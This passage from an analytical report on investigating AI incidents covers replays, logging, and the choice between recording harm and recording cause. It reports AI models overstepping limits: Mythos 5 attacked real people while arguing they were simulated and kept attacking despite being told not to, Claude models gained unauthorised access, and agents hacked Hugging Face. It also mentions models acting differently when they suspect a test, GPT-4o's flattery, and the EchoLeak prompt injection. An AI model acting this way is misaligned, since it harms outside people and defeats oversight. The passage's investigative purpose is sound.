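| Rewarded guess | The developer's training records | Permit "I don't know" |

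It makes sense to check the screen and the retrieved documents first, because the investigator can spot a cut warning or an old leaflet there without running an experiment. For the other causes, the investigator should change one factor at a time and run each version repeatedly, since random decoding can change the answer. Running the original question and five altered versions twenty times each would produce only 120 short answers, so the computing would cost little.

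A single replay can't identify the cause, because adding a current page could correct the answer whether the interaction was new, the wording was misleading or the model was guessing. The investigator has to compare several replays. If the warning appears only with the added page, not after a fair rewording, the model probably lacked the fact or could not retrieve it. A switch to "I don't know" suggests the original answer was a guess, but doesn't prove that a reward taught the model to guess. The developer would have to test that by comparing versions trained with different rewards.

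Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact version of the model and system, along with settings such as the degree of randomness. They want developers and the companies that deploy AI systems to keep fuller logs for investigators, covering both the model and the software around it. A log of changes to the product would also help, because an update may have caused a fault that first appeared after it.

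Even investigators with complete records may only be able to form a hypothesis about what caused an incident. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the model and its training, but could conclude only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

### A replay that tested an explanation

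The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran this kind of replay after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised, potentially harmful action against real people unconnected with the test, although no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model described them as simulated. A reader of the transcript might conclude that this false belief caused the behaviour and that clearer information would have prevented it.

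*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary, because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would be out of scope and harm a real person.

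After an average of about four additions, the model acknowledged the harm more often than not when asked. But even with all 16 additions, it carried on with the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Missing information was therefore not the main explanation. A direct prohibition worked much better than facts about the target, but it still failed 12% of the time, which is far too often for a safeguard against serious harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They found that its clearly invalid arguments always favoured the view that the target was simulated, which supports this explanation. They suspect the cause is training that favours completing tasks, but they had no information about the training and call their evidence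 for this cause relatively indirect. An outside investigator studying the assistant that guessed would also lack information about its training.

The replay also shows why questioning a model after an incident isn't enough. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked directly but then acted against it when it resumed the task. Even if a hospital's assistant gives the correct warning when asked a simple test question about the two drugs, the hospital still needs to replay the nurse's full conversation.

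Replays are less informative if the model recognises them as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it identified the simulation too often. In a broader set of 100 scenarios, Anthropic's newer models attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. The researchers couldn't tell whether training had fixed the problem or the models behaved well because they had recognised the test.

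The model's behaviour was only one of the causes. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. It has since investigated the model and worked on the security of its tests.

Four other incidents involved a similar false belief with a different origin. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Correcting the configuration is an obvious first step, even if the models' behaviour also needs work. "The model believed it was in a simulation" would describe both sets of incidents without showing that the belief had different causes.

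### What organisations did after reported incidents

If organisations regularly matched their responses to causes, a large collection of incidents might show which fixes go with which failures. In *When AI Fails, What Works*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 media articles about AI incidents from three collections, including the AI Incident Database. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the actions each article explicitly mentioned, and found some in 6,893 articles. The other 29% yielded no usable response.

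The researchers then sorted the responses with 32 labels and allowed up to five per article, for a total of 23,994. About 40% of these labels did not fit an existing MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which its developers had built from published frameworks. The researchers added four new categories:

- restricting or withdrawing a system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial and market measures, such as compensation
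- denying responsibility or harm

Several of their examples involve confident false outputs. Courts fined lawyers who had submitted cases invented by chatbots, including two who paid a total of $5,000 for six false citations. One lawyer in Texas also had to take a course on generative AI. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that left the airline owing a customer $482.

These responses may prevent further harm, but they don't depend on why the chatbot was wrong. A fine gives lawyers a reason to check citations, and switching off a chatbot stops its false answers, whether the model guessed or misread a document.

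Popchanovska and colleagues present their taxonomy as a way to link diagnosis with remedy, but they coded only the responses. Their data therefore can't show whether companies with retrieval faults repaired retrieval, or whether any response worked. They describe the taxonomy as "primarily descriptive and evaluative". The counts also measure press coverage, since a widely reported incident can appear in many articles and reporters may never learn about a technical repair.

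### The case for sorting by harm

Harm categories have advantages. A regulator can tell within days that a patient died, and can decide which reports are urgent without knowing whether a model guessed or used an old leaflet. Temporary measures often don't depend on the cause either. A hospital could prevent harm from all six causes by suspending the assistant or requiring a pharmacist to check every answer about drug combinations. Similarly, the safety net for missed cancer follow-up worked whatever the doctor had been thinking.

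People outside the company also rarely have the evidence to name a cause. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. They could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a trusted request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

Labelling the cause early can also do harm. Physicians in Zwaan's study found about twice as many biases when a case ended badly, and someone filling in a form the day after a death could just as easily see sycophancy in an ordinary answer. Recording the outcome, such as "patient died", is much less open to this error.

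Whether these advantages are enough depends on what the records are for. The National Academies committee listed five purposes for measuring diagnostic error, and harm categories serve some much better than others.

| Purpose | How far records of harm alone would help with false AI answers |
|---|---|
| Finding out how common errors are and what kinds occur | They count serious cases, but a rate also requires the number of questions that users asked |
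| Finding causes and risks | They show which uses are dangerous, but not why the answers were false |
| Testing whether a fix works | They can show a fall in total harm, but may miss a fix that removes one cause among several |
| Education and training | They show staff what is at stake, but not what to do differently |
| Accountability | They establish that someone may owe an explanation or compensation |

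Suppose a hospital has 60 false drug answers a year, ten from each of the six causes. If it repairs its search tool so that it never returns old leaflets, the total falls only to 50. Ordinary variation from year to year could hide a drop of that size, and the hospital might abandon a fix that had worked. If it recorded the cause of each error, it would see that errors from old leaflets had fallen from ten to none.

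The committee thought it was too early to use measures of diagnostic error for accountability because medicine had no reliable way to identify such errors. By contrast, several new AI laws require companies to report serious harm. That is reasonable when the event is a death clearly linked to the system, but comparing companies by their number of false outputs would run into the same lack of a reliable way to identify errors.

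Reporting incidents for accountability may prevent some harm even without a detailed study of their causes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite research on US state laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general. Those laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful.

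Wei and Heim also explain why one scheme can rarely serve every purpose. They compared reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, along seven dimensions, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. They found that accountability and learning often require opposite choices. For example, a company may share an embarrassing mistake with a body that only uses reports for learning, but hide it from one that can impose a fine.

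American aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so the design doesn't guarantee participation. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join as readily as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

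A scheme that starts with serious harm also misses most chances to learn. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Even if a pharmacist stops the nurse in time, the old leaflet is still in the database and can mislead the next person who asks.

The argument for harm categories is therefore convincing for the first report and for legal accountability, but it does not justify permanently leaving the cause out of the record.

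### Recording harm first and causes later

One way to keep the advantages of both is to record the event and the harm immediately, then investigate and add as many causes as the evidence supports. Wei and Heim similarly suggest that companies report severe AI incidents soon after discovering them and amend the reports later.

AISI detected the incident on 28 July 2026 and published its first report on 4 August. AISI (2026) describes that report as a first step towards understanding the causes. The analysis of the model's behaviour appeared on 23 October, about 12 weeks after the discovery. If AISI had needed to enter a final cause within the EU's usual 15-day limit, it might have chosen the false belief, which its replay later showed to be an inadequate explanation.

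A dangerous fault can stay in use while investigators look for its cause, so a hospital should take temporary precautions, such as the pharmacist's check, as soon as it knows about the harm. Investigations also take time and money, and they can expose private information.

Confidentiality can limit who sees the evidence. The prompt that misled the nurse may contain the patient's diagnoses and medicines, and the developer may regard its instructions and training methods as trade secrets. For the AISI investigation, Anthropic and the institute agreed that a few researchers on each side could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Hospitals could make similar arrangements, but only if the logs still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange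 for no storage. A hospital that chose this option to protect patients' privacy might later be unable to investigate why a patient was harmed.

Wei and Heim warn that companies may also deliberately document less if they expect the records to appear in a lawsuit. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in court. The same protection could make it harder for an injured patient to prove a claim, which is another reason to keep reports for learning separate from reports for accountability.

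Investigating an AI incident can take a lot of work. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused mostly on one week of the agents' activity and left out related events. Finding every incident can take even more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth after discovering that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts drawn from a wider range and found nothing else as serious. Few hospitals could attempt anything similar, though a single question about two drugs is much easier to replay than days of activity by many agents.

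Language models could do some of this work, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes an experiment that used them to suggest causes from incident reports. But they need more than a short description of what happened. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested models on failures in cloud computing and found that they often repeated the symptom or invented a plausible cause. In one case, a model correctly identified that file uploads had failed, but blamed a general fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. Similarly, a model given only the nurse's report could write "the assistant hallucinated" without identifying the cause.

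A hospital can compare what appeared on screen with the logs, and its vendor can check the retrieved documents, but usually only the developer can examine how the model was trained. The hospital may have no direct relationship with the developer. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. Reports about AI may also stop at the company nearest the user unless that company has to pass them on. Ezell and colleagues propose secure programmes that give investigators access to the model version involved, but they note regulators may lack the expertise to use that access.

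The effort a full investigation takes is a good reason not to require one for every false answer, but a weaker reason to leave causes off the form, because checking the display and the retrieved documents takes little effort if someone has kept the records. A hospital could make these checks for near misses as well, and save replays and requests to the developer for incidents that are severe or keep recurring.

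The form would also need a "cause unknown" option and a field showing whether a named cause is based on a suspicion, a log or a replay. If investigators always had to choose a cause, they would have the same reason to guess as a model that gets no credit for answering "I don't know". Later readers then couldn't tell the guesses from the findings.
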